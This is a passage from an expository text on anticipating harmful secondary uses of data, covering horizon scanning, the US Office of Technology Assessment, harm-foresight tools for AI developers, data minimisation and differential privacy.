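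Another option is to consult groups separately. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology*, studied devices that record a touch and replay it elsewhere. They met potential users first, then specialists in fields such as law and psychology, and finally touch-technology researchers. The users supplied the weak signals, so the technology researchers had to respond to other people's worries instead of starting from their own. For electricity meters, a comparable exercise might have included a tenant, an insurer and a police officer.

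### Who acts on a warning

A list of emerging issues is useful only if someone is responsible for acting on it. *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* explains that conservation organisations often ignore the results of scans because scanning is detached from their established priorities. It proposes that organisations assess each issue together and each state in advance what would trigger a response.

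An organisation with a vague worry about how its data might be used can commit in advance to act if a specific event, called a trigger, occurs. For example, an electricity company might decide that if police ever ask for the records of a whole postcode instead of a named suspect, its lawyers must review the request before anyone runs a search. The company can set this rule without knowing how likely such a request is or when it might come, but it needs to choose someone who can refuse the request.

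The ICO is better placed than most horizon scanners to act on what it finds, because it can issue guidance and enforce the law. But it promised guidance on internet-connected devices in its 2022 report and was still planning in 2025 to publish it that spring. Companies went on selling the devices while the ICO met manufacturers and convened a citizens' jury, though this consultation may well have improved the guidance.

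## Technology assessment

A technology assessment is a study of one subject's likely effects, meant to help legislators or officials decide what to do about it. It is more detailed than a horizon scan, which usually covers each issue in a few paragraphs.

Suppose a company invents a radar sensor that hangs from the ceiling of a care home and raises an alarm when a resident falls. A scan might briefly describe the sensor and note a risk to privacy. An assessment would examine how many falls it catches and what else its signal reveals, such as how well residents sleep or how long night staff spend in each room. It would identify who stands to gain or lose, including residents, families, staff, owners and insurers. It would also compare the probable results of legislators' options, such as making homes delete the recordings after a week, forbidding managers to use them against staff, or leaving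 the decision to each home.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Members of Congress had been relying on the president's agencies for technical advice, often about those agencies' own plans. One congressman, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, complained that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The law required OTA to give early indications of a technology's probable good and bad effects, and to compare other ways of reaching the same goal. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before it closed in 1995.

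The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process* describes how the office approved studies. A study began with a request, usually from the chair of a congressional committee and its senior member from the other party. Staff checked that they had the resources, that they could provide useful information and that both parties were interested. The director then took a proposal to a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, which decided whether to go ahead.

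Next, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assembled an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. Staff wanted a wide range of views, so they did not ask the panel to agree. They kept responsibility for the conclusions themselves. They also hired contractors to analyse data and write case studies. An OTA flow chart also lists surveys, site visits and workshops. Outside experts reviewed the draft, the director approved it and the board authorised its release. A full assessment took one to two years.

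The finished report described policy options without recommending one, which made it easier for both parties to use.

### The 1986 study of federal records

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986) addressed secondary use. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a federal agency could not use personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent. The main exception was a "routine use" compatible with the original purpose. Agencies had no guidance on what counted as routine, so the exception came to cover many kinds of information exchange.

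When Congress passed the act, most federal records were on paper, and comparing millions of them by hand was impractical. By 1986, computers had made three practices common or increasingly so. In computer matching, software compares two sets of records and lists the people who appear in both. In 1977, for example, officials compared the federal payroll with welfare records to find employees receiving improper payments. In front-end verification, an agency checks an applicant's statements against other databases before paying anything. In computer profiling, software searches for people whose records fit a description, such as that of a typical fraudster.

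OTA surveyed federal agencies because nobody in government was collecting the basic facts. Agencies reported 539 record systems containing 3.5 billion records. The true number of records was certainly higher, because OTA had asked only about each agency's ten largest systems, and the tax service, the Army and the Navy did not reply. Agencies audited only about 13 percent of the reported systems for quality. Of the 37 agencies that answered a question about the costs and benefits of matching records, three had analysed them beforehand and four afterwards.

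OTA's main warning was that agencies were rapidly creating a "de facto national database" on most Americans, with the social security number as its identifier. In the 1960s Congress had considered a proposal for a National Data Center but remained unconvinced, partly because members feared the centre would expand beyond its limited role. OTA recognised that linking separate databases could produce much the same result without anyone proposing it.

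OTA also saw that the Privacy Act relied on people to notice when agencies misused their records. This was hard once agencies compared whole databases. Someone might learn about a match only from the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, or from an official who questioned them about the result.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) asked for the figures needed to judge whether profiling worked. Drug agents used a profile to pick out couriers at airports. In Detroit, they had found narcotics in 77 of the 96 encounters in which they searched someone, but these figures left out anyone they had stopped and not searched. OTA cited a two-step test from William Conley, who had written about the profile. The first step is to find what share of people arrested earlier had a given trait, and the second is to find what share of all passengers have it. If 90 percent of couriers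 and 30 percent of all other passengers buy one-way tickets, and one passenger in 10,000 is a courier, then only about one in 3,300 passengers with a one-way ticket is a courier.

The report gave Congress four options: do nothing, regulate the three practices individually, strengthen oversight (possibly with an independent data protection board), or commission a broader study of information policy. OTA did not recommend any of them, but it said that doing nothing would in effect endorse the national database, which suggests that it opposed that option.

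### What Congress did, and what came true

Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in October 1988. According to *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), agencies must sign a written agreement for each matching programme, analyse its costs and benefits, and notify people that their records may be matched. Before cutting someone's benefits, an agency must check that the information is accurate and let the person contest it. Each participating agency must also have a data integrity board to approve its agreements. Congress chose to regulate matching with boards inside the agencies rather than an independent one.

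It is hard to say how much of this was due to OTA. A Senate committee had held hearings on matching in 1982, and three months after OTA's report the Government Accountability Office (GAO) was already commenting on a bill in *S. 2756, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1986* (1986). OTA probably gave legislators better evidence for something many of them already wanted to do.

The act made little difference to agencies' decisions in its first years. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) identified 71 matching programmes, examined 277 agreements in depth, and found that the new boards had not refused or cancelled any programme as a result of the new process. Some bad proposals may never have reached a board, but GAO also found no evidence that boards used the privacy requirements to decide whether to approve a match. Many of the cost-benefit analyses were poor or missing.

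OTA's forecast has held up well. Ortiz reports that agencies throughout the executive branch run matching programmes, some involving millions of records. In 2022, the Justice Department arranged to send the tax service the names and social security numbers of people who owed the government money, and to receive their addresses in return. There is still no single database, and agencies need an agreement for each programme the act covers, but OTA had only said that the links would have a similar effect. The forecast was not very bold, though, because the number of matches had almost tripled between 1980 and 1984.

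The act has large gaps. It exempts several kinds of matching, including some for law enforcement and taxation, and it does not cover matches with commercial data. The Senate's original bill had included private organisations, but the House removed them. In 2022 a House committee was holding hearings about federal law enforcement buying personal data from LexisNexis. In 1995 Congress also ended the requirement for regular reports on matching, so by 2022 nobody had an accurate count of the programmes, a problem OTA had complained of in 1986.

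### Why OTA closed and who does this work now

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 as part of a wider effort to shrink the government. OTA's budget that year was $21.3 million. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, praised OTA's staff but said other agencies could do the same work.

Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased, and often cited its study of President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In a paper that also praised OTA's independence, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of OTA of putting discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Three outside reviewers, whom Heritage considered unsympathetic to missile defence, had commended the study. Rush Holt, a former congressman, later said that OTA had simply recognised that the technology would not work as its supporters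 claimed. The Congressional Research Service also quotes a scholar who pointed out that one party had dominated Congress for most of OTA's life, so the other was likely to suspect bias whatever was in the reports.

GAO gradually took over some of the work. Its 2002 pilot study assessed biometric technologies for border control, such as fingerprint readers, and consulted 35 outside experts on issues that included the effects on privacy and civil liberties. GAO completed 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a dedicated science and technology office with plans to expand from 49 analysts to 140. GAO has an advantage over OTA because it also audits agencies, so it can check what happened after a law passed, as it did with computer matching. The law that created OTA is still in force, and Congress could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but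 the final budget included no money for it.

European parliaments set up offices modelled on OTA and have kept them. The Dutch office, now the Rathenau Institute, was founded in 1986. According to the OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023), it now concentrates on problems such as deepfakes and cyber resilience, and GAO has assessed ways to speed up vaccine development. The OECD calls this approach "solution-centric" because it starts with a problem rather than a device. Britain's parliamentary office has examined uses of big data in several policy areas, and the Norwegian Board of Technology published a study of predictive policing in 2015.

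### Changing who takes part, and when

Assessors have developed several variants of OTA's procedure. The table shows what each one changes, using the care-home sensor as an example.

| Variant | Change to the procedure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory assessment | Citizens take part as well as experts | Residents, relatives and night staff discuss what the sensor should record |
| Constructive assessment | Assessors work with designers while the design can still change | Engineers agree to store fall alerts but not the radar signal |
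| Real-time assessment | Social researchers work alongside scientists throughout the research | A sociologist in the laboratory studies each new thing the radar turns out to detect |
| Anticipatory governance | People explore several futures and prepare to respond to them | The home plans for a police request, a new algorithm and a takeover by an insurer |

Rieder and Simon (2017) explain in *Big data and technology assessment* that participatory assessment can serve different purposes at different times. Early on, when nobody knows much about a technology's effects, citizens can help imagine what might happen and say whether they would want it. Once the technology is in use and disputed, citizens can describe harms that experts have missed. For example, a night nurse might be the first to notice that a manager was using a fall sensor to time her breaks.

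Critics usually complain that nobody has to listen to the citizens consulted. In some consultations, experts only explain the science, and the public is expected to agree. Rieder and Simon argue that participants must be able to affect regulation, and that stopping a technology, at least temporarily, must be a real option.

Constructive assessment, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s, addresses the dilemma of control by influencing a design while it is still easy to change. But the participants may all take the product for granted. Genus and Stirling warn that efforts to make innovation responsible can focus on how to follow a chosen path instead of which path to choose. The care-home group might spend months on the sensor's settings without asking whether the home should hire another night nurse.

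Real-time assessment, which the American researchers David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed in 2002, makes technology assessment continuous. It suits a sensor whose abilities are still emerging, but it ends with the research project unless somebody funds it further, and many new uses of stored data appear long after the project is over.

Anticipatory governance, also associated with Guston, is based on the idea that people can influence the future. Participants build scenarios of different futures and work out what they would need to cope with each. The method is hard to test because, unlike a forecast, a set of scenarios can rarely be wrong. A better test would be whether the exercise led to something useful, such as a deletion rule that later kept data away from an insurer.

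Responsible innovation, which the European Union adopted as a theme in its research funding, combines several of these ideas. Its proponents ask researchers to explore possible effects, listen to a wide range of people, reflect on their own motives and change course based on what they learn. Genus and Stirling object that these principles largely neglect power. If residents want the recordings deleted and the home's owner wants to sell them, listening and reflection will not determine whose wishes prevail.

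### Big data as a subject and a rival

Big data is an unusual subject for assessors because it can also compete with them. Rieder and Simon identify three areas of competition: finding out what the public thinks, exploring the future and advising governments.

Assessors learn what people think through surveys and discussion groups, which are slow and expensive. Software can search millions of social media posts for opinions almost immediately. To study the future, assessors ask groups to discuss several possibilities, while data analysts look for patterns in past records and calculate what will probably happen next. Assessors advise but do not decide, whereas data systems increasingly go beyond describing what has happened to predicting what will happen, recommending an action and sometimes carrying it out.

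A government department short of time and money may well prefer the software, whose numerical results look objective. Rieder and Simon think that much of the threat comes from this appearance of objectivity, and that data scientists usually know the limits of their methods. They want assessors to work with data scientists, using software to track trends and map disagreements, and deciding through discussion what the results mean.

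They warn about what might happen, and do not show that any parliament has replaced its assessors with software. But they are right that human assessment and software do different jobs. Software that learns from past records can forecast only the kinds of use those records contain, so people still have to think of new ones.

Using big data to assess big data is also awkward in practice. People do not post online to help governments measure public opinion, so an assessor who analyses their posts to learn how they feel about surveillance is making a secondary use of their data.

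### When a technology has no fixed purpose

Assessment is easiest when a technology has a specific purpose. Assessors studying a new vaccine know what it is for, who will receive it and roughly which harms to look for. A Wi-Fi router that can also recognise people by their walk has no such clearly defined scope, so assessors would have to decide whether to study the router, the recognition software, the companies that hold the data or everyone who might want it.

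The OECD advises assessors to say whether they are studying a technology, a chain of suppliers and users, or a whole system such as transport. Broader studies identify more interactions between technologies, but they take longer and need more information and more kinds of expertise. Critics of the US Office of Technology Assessment said it had failed to identify effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact. Many new uses of sensor data come from such interactions.

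The 1986 study suggests a way to make the task manageable. OTA organised its analysis around what agencies did with data (matching, verifying and profiling) rather than around particular computers. Those practices outlasted the machines, so the analysis remained useful. Assessors of sensors could likewise study the effects of identifying people, following their movements or inferring their health, whichever device supplies the signal.

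This worked for OTA partly because it studied a limited group of organisations that it could survey, even if some did not reply. Nobody has a list of everyone who can receive a Wi-Fi signal or buy location data, so an assessor of sensors would struggle to say how many people each practice affects.

### Three criticisms and the replies

Critics often say assessments arrive too late. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) often came out well after Congress had made its decision. OTA's defenders reply that staff also gave briefings, testimony and shorter papers while a study was under way. The 1986 report came out more than two years before Congress passed the law on computer matching, so timing was not the problem in that case. The criticism is more serious for current software, which can change a great deal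 during an 18-month assessment.

Another criticism is that experts decide which questions matter. In a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Richard Sclove argued that OTA sometimes gave a misleading impression of objectivity and hid the value judgements involved in setting up a study. A former OTA employee called the charge that it excluded citizens "outrageous", and nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in its panels and workshops. But another former employee, Fred Wood, who directed the 1986 project, acknowledged that participation through organised groups might not be fully balanced.

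The 1986 advisory panel had 20 members, including nine academics, several people from business, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union and the director of Atlanta's public library. None was listed as a welfare claimant, although agencies used matching heavily in benefit programmes. A claimant could have explained what happens to a family when a false match stops its payments.

The last complaint is that assessors have little power over decisions. Rieder and Simon reply that this is deliberate, because people are more likely to trust advisers who do not also decide. They accept that some reports will go unused and do not regard this as a failure. This is a reasonable defence of an office that advises an elected parliament, which should be free to reject advice, but it is less convincing for participatory assessment, where organisers ask citizens for their time on the understanding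 that their views might matter.

The early record of the data integrity boards shows that reviewers given formal power may not use it. Unlike OTA, the boards were part of the agencies that wanted the matches.

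## Tools that help researchers and developers foresee harm

Horizon scanners and assessors usually study technology that others are building. Its developers know about it sooner and can change it more easily, so it would help if they could foresee harmful uses themselves.

### What eye-tracking researchers foresee

Eye trackers record where a person is looking. They were once laboratory instruments, but falling prices are bringing them into marketing, medicine and cars. People have little control over their eye movements, so a recording can reveal things about their health or thinking that they did not mean to disclose.

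For *REFLECTing SPERET*, Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues (2025) asked eye-tracking researchers to reflect on their own projects. At two workshops on privacy and ethics, 20 people, including eight master's students and four professors, filled in a long questionnaire. One question was whether anyone could use their results in a way they had not intended.

Several researchers gave good answers when asked how their work could be misused. One feared that schools might use eye tracking to police children who don't pay attention. Others mentioned advertisers detecting what interests people, and analysts extracting private facts without consent. But one researcher wrote, "I cannot think of a deviated way of using our project results", while allowing that such a use might exist. Another saw no other use for a project "about language and brains". A third replied, "There is no 'system'", and described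 the work as basic research.

These people had chosen to attend an ethics workshop and had time to think, so their colleagues may do worse. The answers may also depend on how the question is worded. If the participant labels are correct, P13 saw no other use for research on language and brains, but also warned that the technology could be used to monitor people's interests.

Saying that no system exists is a weak defence for anyone who collects data, because a recording of someone's gaze can be useful to an insurer even if the researcher never builds a product.

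Hindennach and colleagues also used the answers to build a 26-item scale of how much researchers reflect on ethics and privacy. Another 20 researchers averaged 4.82 out of 7, with higher scores meant to indicate more reflection. But people also score higher if they agree that they sometimes avoid thinking about misuse because their research isn't applied, so a high score can partly reflect that avoidance.

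*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) examined how computer scientists anticipate the unintended consequences of their work. According to *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024), the computer scientists were eager to consider such consequences but had no good process for doing so. None of the 20 people interviewed was actively using the tools others had designed for this.

### What AI developers write down

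A model card is a short document that developers publish with an AI model to describe what it does, what it is for and where it may fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues downloaded the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in July 2024. Of the 461,181 cards, only 64,116, or 14 percent, had a section on risk. In 52,983 of those, the developer had not filled in the details requested in the template, and most of the rest were copies of other cards. Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract the risks, then removed repeats with software and by hand, which left 2,863 distinct risks.

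They compared what developers had written with two other collections. One was an MIT repository of 967 risks that researchers had described in 43 frameworks. The other was the AI Incident Database, which listed 869 media-reported cases of AI failing or causing harm.

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44 percent of the risks they mentioned) and technical failures and limits (37 percent). These two categories accounted for 27 and 24 percent of recorded incidents, respectively, so the developers' worries were reasonable. The table shows the other five categories.

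| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15 percent of incidents. In one, fraudsters used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. A related warning in the catalogue, that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", is true but would not help anyone prevent fraud.

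Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers and developers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. The conclusion about malicious use is clearly right for developers, but the researchers' 17 percent is not far below the 22 percent of incidents. Researchers fell further short than developers on misinformation.

The developers' figures also need careful interpretation because they count all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including copies. A warning that thousands of developers pasted from a popular model's card would count thousands of times. The figures measure what model cards contain, which may not be what their developers thought about.

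Rao and colleagues suggest that malicious use is hard to foresee because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. A developer can test a model for errors, but no test will show how other people intend to use it.

### Why incident reports are an imperfect yardstick

The recorded incidents come from news reports, which are not a fair sample of harm, so they are not a sound basis for judging researchers' worries. Secret uses of data go unreported, and slow harms are hard to trace and seldom make the news. Researchers may therefore have been right to give social and economic harm 18 percent of their attention, even though it made up only 4 percent of recorded incidents.

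The database also counts every incident once, however serious. A warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers counts the same as an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll. Because the shares add up to 100 percent, a wave of deepfake scams would make every other kind of harm look less important, even if those harms were as common as before.

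Merton's self-defeating predictions distort the record too, because developers who worry about bias may prevent the incidents that would have justified the worry.

The findings apply only partly to sensors. Language models make up 62 percent of the models on Hugging Face, and only 9 percent of the catalogued risks involve inputs other than text, such as images or sound. That share is 20 percent among the privacy and security risks, so a similar catalogue for cameras and meters would probably contain more about privacy.

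A model card also describes a particular model, but the uses of a stored recording change with each new algorithm or owner. The incident database doesn't help with harms that involve no AI, such as the army's use of census tables. Builders of sensing technologies probably also find it easier to list the faults of what they have made than the plans of other people. When George Hart asked fellow engineers about the dangers of his electricity monitor, they too proposed passwords and encryption.

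### Impact assessments

A privacy impact assessment starts by describing a planned system, including its purpose, what information it will collect, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. The assessor then lists the privacy risks and proposes ways to reduce them. US federal agencies must publish these assessments for systems that collect personal information. The GDPR requires a similar document, called a data protection impact assessment, when a use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people.

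In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this work. They collected 499 assessments from five US agencies, but could cleanly separate the description of the system from the analysis of its risks in only 73. They gave five models the descriptions and compared the models' answers with what the agencies had written.

The best model was GPT-5.4-mini. On average, 44 percent of the risks it listed matched one of the agency's, and it found 42 percent of the agency's risks. It scored 0.40 on a measure that combines the two, where 1 is perfect. Submitting the assessment of a different, randomly chosen system would have scored about 0.19. All the models were small, so a stronger one might do better.

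The five models missed 91 percent of the risks to people's ability to see, correct or challenge their records, but only 31 percent of the risks of security breaches and unauthorised access. Like the developers who wrote model cards, they were better at identifying technical faults than the effects on people afterwards.

This test treats the agency's assessment as the right answer, so a model that noticed a danger the officials had missed would lose marks. The scores measure agreement with experts, who may not have foreseen the harms either. In 95 passages, the agencies stated that they found no risk.

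Impact assessments have a more basic weakness in foreseeing secondary uses, because they start from the system's intended purpose. An assessor who knows that meter readings are for billing can ask whether billing staff might misuse them, but nothing on the form would prompt the assessor to ask about Alabama's health insurance rules. Teams also tend to write the assessment once and not revise it. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping it up to date, which would give someone a reason to look again when the data get a new owner.

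*Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that is meant to get developers to look beyond a product's stated purpose. The developer describes the product, lists its intended and unintended uses, and says who might exploit it. The developer then picks the most serious of 12 types of privacy risk and plans a response. One version is a plain worksheet. In the other, a language model suggests uses and risks, then asks questions to help the developer think of remedies. A participant in an early trial did not like "assuming our user doing something pretty bad", and such reluctance is a good reason to have software suggest possible misuses.

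To compare the versions, Lee and colleagues recruited 24 people who worked on AI products but were not privacy experts, and randomly assigned 12 to each version. Each participant assessed one of two imaginary products, one of which was an assistant that summarises meetings. They had 25 minutes to identify three risks and 15 minutes to plan responses. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version each participant had used.

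The experts preferred the reports by people who had help from the language model. They rated the risks in those reports as more relevant, more severe, more correct and more clearly explained. They also rated the planned responses as more effective and better suited to the risks.

This is evidence of better ideas, at least in the experts' opinion. But everyone in the study used some version of Privy, so the comparison measures the benefit of adding a language model to a worksheet, but not whether the worksheet itself improves on unaided thought. Participants also chose from a list of known types of risk, so they had little need to discover new ones. Because the products were imaginary, nobody can check whether the predicted harms came true.

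### Written scenarios

Wu and colleagues used a method called Future Ripples in their workshops on recording and replaying touch. Participants start with a weak signal, an early sign of a possible change, and turn it into a "what if" question. They write the direct consequences on notes, then add the consequences of each one in widening rings. Finally, they propose ways to encourage the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones.

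One group imagined replaying hugs from relatives who had died. They asked who would own a recorded hug, and pointed out that AI might create an artificial one from old videos of a person who never consented. Another group expected AI to learn a music teacher's skills from recorded lessons and then replace the teacher. Participants also thought touch data would support new forms of surveillance.

People with no special training in foresight thought of these secondary uses of sensor data before the devices were common. But many of the uses extend what social media and AI companies already do. It is less clear that the method would help people think of something like predicting race from a chest X-ray, which resembled nothing radiologists knew.

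*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers from the preceding ten years that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Only 10 aimed mainly to anticipate threats. Another 22 gathered people's needs and values, 12 helped marginalised groups imagine the technology they wanted, 10 tried to provoke ethical reflection, and 5 explored reactions to novel devices. Most were not attempts at prediction, so it would be unfair to judge them by how well they predicted.

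The papers on threats tended to cover whichever technology was fashionable at the time: internet-connected homes in 2019, virtual and augmented reality in 2022 and 2023, and AI in 2024. With this focus, researchers could easily miss an old sensor whose data have become more revealing, as the privacy regulator did in its horizon scans.

When researchers in these studies had people evaluate a scenario, they asked for opinions of it. Barnett and colleagues mention no study that compared its scenarios with events years later. A group that explores several futures can fairly use the usual defence that scenarios prepare people for uncertainty and do not predict anything. But a paper that sets out to anticipate threats makes a claim that can be checked. The 2019 warnings about children and internet-connected devices are now old enough to test.

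One advantage of scenarios is that people can write them before a product exists. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, gave people and a language model short stories about biased AI systems in hiring and medical diagnosis, and asked what harm each system might do. They point out that methods based on documentation or past incidents need a system that has already taken shape, when it is harder to change, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. The dilemma matters less for an existing archive of recordings, where the owner decides whether to allow the next use.

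### Software that finds or generates harms

Some programs search for harms that have already happened, and others use a language model to generate possible new ones. Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), designed for people building applications with language models, does both. For example, a developer writing instructions for an English-to-French translator sees a warning symbol. Clicking it brings up news articles about related problems and a list of possible uses and harms.

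The table compares Farsight with three other tools of its generation and with RiskLens, a newer tool that Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built to match products with past incidents.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| AHA! | A description of how someone will use an AI system | Examples of harm to different groups of people |
| BLIP | Online articles about technology | Summaries of past harms, sorted by the part of life they affected |
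| Farsight | A developer's instructions to a language model | Related news articles, and generated uses, affected people and harms |
| ExploreGen | An AI technology | Possible uses, each with a risk level under the EU's AI Act |
| RiskLens | A description of a product | Five past incidents, with generated scenarios, risk ratings and remedies |

Tools that retrieve examples of harm find real cases, but only of harms that have already happened. A language model can also generate harms that haven't happened yet, though a developer has no easy way to tell which are plausible. Pang and colleagues chose retrieval for BLIP partly because earlier attempts to generate consequences with a language model had given rather generic results.

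BLIP uses a language model to find and summarise harms reported in outlets such as *Wired* and *The Verge*, and had collected about 5,700 summaries by 2024. In one study, nine computer science researchers listed harmful consequences of technology in their field from memory and by searching online, and BLIP let them add an average of 7.00 more. In a second study, six other researchers used BLIP to look for harms relevant to their own projects. All found several, in less than 15 minutes on average.

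The first study measured an increase in the number of ideas. A catalogue makes it easy to produce a longer list, and the measure counts trivial and serious harms equally. Still, participants came across consequences they "had never considered", and the second study suggests that some of these were relevant to their work.

BLIP lists only harms that have already happened, so it cannot include an entirely new use. This matters less if most new uses are variations on old ones. A firm that rents out electric scooters could learn from Strava's map even if no one has published a map of scooter rides.

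RiskLens tries to find the most relevant cases automatically. A language model describes the product by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field in which people will use it and the scale of its operation. The software then scores each of 2,034 past incidents with the formula

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Here m₁ is 1 if the product and the incident share the first feature and 0 otherwise, and so on for the other features. The number s measures how similar the two written descriptions are. Training sets the weights β and the constant b, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The type of technology has the largest weight, 1.178, followed by the field of use, at 1.058.

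For an email marketing product, RiskLens picked a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A simpler program that compared only the wording of the descriptions picked a case in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous challenge to a user. GPT-4o, as judge, selected the RiskLens choice in 212 of 246 such comparisons (86.2 percent).

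GPT-4o had also assigned the features and supplied the relevance ratings used in training, so this test partly measured whether RiskLens had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's ratings. One of RiskLens's creators judged 50 of the pairs separately and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 percent of them, which is some evidence that GPT-4o's ratings were reasonable.

Tang and colleagues recognise that a case from another field can hold a useful lesson, but the formula gives more weight to incidents that share the product's technology and field. This could be a problem for sensors. The scooter company, for example, might see other scooter companies' accidents ranked above the jogging map.

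In the user study, 21 people familiar with AI wrote plans for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised their plans. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 qualities measured, including completeness and clarity. The study had no control group, and only the participants rated the plans. Most people would probably prefer their second draft after spending up to two hours on the subject, even without the software.

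### How to test these tools against events

The BLIP, Privy and RiskLens studies did not check whether the harms that participants listed later occurred. Tang and colleagues tried RiskLens on 150 products from after October 2024, and GPT-4o preferred its choice to the simpler program's in 85.3 percent of cases. This shows that the ranking still worked on newer products, but GPT-4o was again rating relevance. Tang and colleagues had some of the data needed to check for later harms, since their collection contains 1,688 incidents added after October 2024. They could have used RiskLens to propose harms for older products, then looked for those harms among the later incidents.

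Such a test would also have problems, because most products never appear in an incident database. A product may be absent because it is harmless or obscure, or because its makers acted on a warning.

Language models are also hard to test for foresight because they may have been trained on reports of the harms they are asked to predict. A recent model might well predict that a map of joggers' routes could expose military bases, because the Strava story was in the news in 2018 and may be in its training data. A fair test would need a model whose training ended before the events, or a set of predictions that researchers seal now and check in five years.

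The researchers would also have to count false alarms, since a tool that lists enough harms will get some right. They could compare the tool's predictions with a fixed list of ten common harms, using the same list for every product. If the tool predicted no better than the list, developers could just use the list.

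## Limiting harm without predicting it

Suppose a town plans to put cameras on its lamp posts to count the people using each pedestrian crossing, so that it can time the lights. Nobody can list everything that police, advertisers or future software might do with the video. But even without such a list, the town can decide how much the cameras record, who may use the recordings and how easy the cameras will be to take down.

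### Recording less

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more data than a stated purpose needs. The town needs only a number for each crossing, so each camera could count people itself, send out the total and never store a picture. By the data-processing inequality, no later algorithm could recover a face from the total.

Mascareñas (2021), in *Investing in “Privacy-at-the-Sensor” Civic Technologies*, recommends removing sensitive details before anything reaches digital storage, because anyone who holds digital data can copy it and pass it on. A sensor could also record only when a certain kind of object appears, or report only whether one is present. Some products already do something similar. Hamblen (2025), in *Smart City smarts*, reports that the city of Peachtree Corners is monitoring pedestrians with low-resolution cameras that don't use face recognition.

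Recording less can make a sensor less effective. Mascareñas compares two ways to detect when an old person living alone has fallen. Cameras would probably detect more falls, but strain sensors, which measure the building flexing slightly, would reveal less about the person. A missed fall could be fatal. Recording less also makes errors harder to find. If the town's cameras fail to detect people in wheelchairs, there will be no video that people can check to discover the problem.

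Passers-by can't tell what software a camera is running. The website Stacey on IoT describes Sony technology that processes images on the camera instead of sending them to the cloud, but companies that use it don't have to choose the most private settings. A strain sensor can't take photographs whatever software it runs, but an update could turn a camera that only counts people back into an ordinary one.

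Lowering the resolution often protects people less than one might expect, as the Irish electricity readings and the blurred phone locations showed.

The town could instead keep the video for a day, check the counts and delete it. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, doubted that deletion was dependable. PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014) points out that storage systems keep several copies in different places, and that a company may not recognise all the data it holds about someone. Data brokers can also reconstruct deleted facts from other sources, a problem that *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* raises about laws that leave individuals to request deletion. These are good reasons not to promise complete erasure, but deletion still limits harm, because a thief who breaks into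 the town's system would get one day of video instead of a year's.

### Differential privacy

When an organisation needs data from individuals but only wants to learn about the group, it can add random errors that hide each person's answer and largely cancel out in the total. Differential privacy is a way to measure how much protection these errors give.

Let M be a method of releasing data that involves some chance. Let x and x′ be any two data sets that differ in one person's record, and let E be any set of possible results. The method is ε-differentially private if

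P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E)

Changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. If ε is zero, the results are equally likely whatever the records contain, so privacy is perfect but the results are useless. Larger values of ε give more accurate results but less privacy.

For example, suppose 10,000 electricity meters each report once a night whether the house is empty. Each meter gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. An empty house is then three times as likely as an occupied one to send "empty", so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. A burglar who thought a house had a 10 percent chance of being empty should raise that to 25 percent after seeing the report "empty".

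The utility can still estimate the total. If a share f of the houses is empty, the expected share of "empty" reports is

0.75f + 0.25(1 − f) = 0.25 + 0.5f

If "empty" makes up 30 percent of the reports, f is about 10 percent. With 10,000 houses, this estimate is usually within two percentage points of the truth.

The protection weakens with repeated reports. If the burglar knows that a house is either empty all week or occupied all week, he can go by the more common answer in seven nightly reports and be right about 93 percent of the time. The limit on the ratio rises from 3 to 3⁷, or 2,187.

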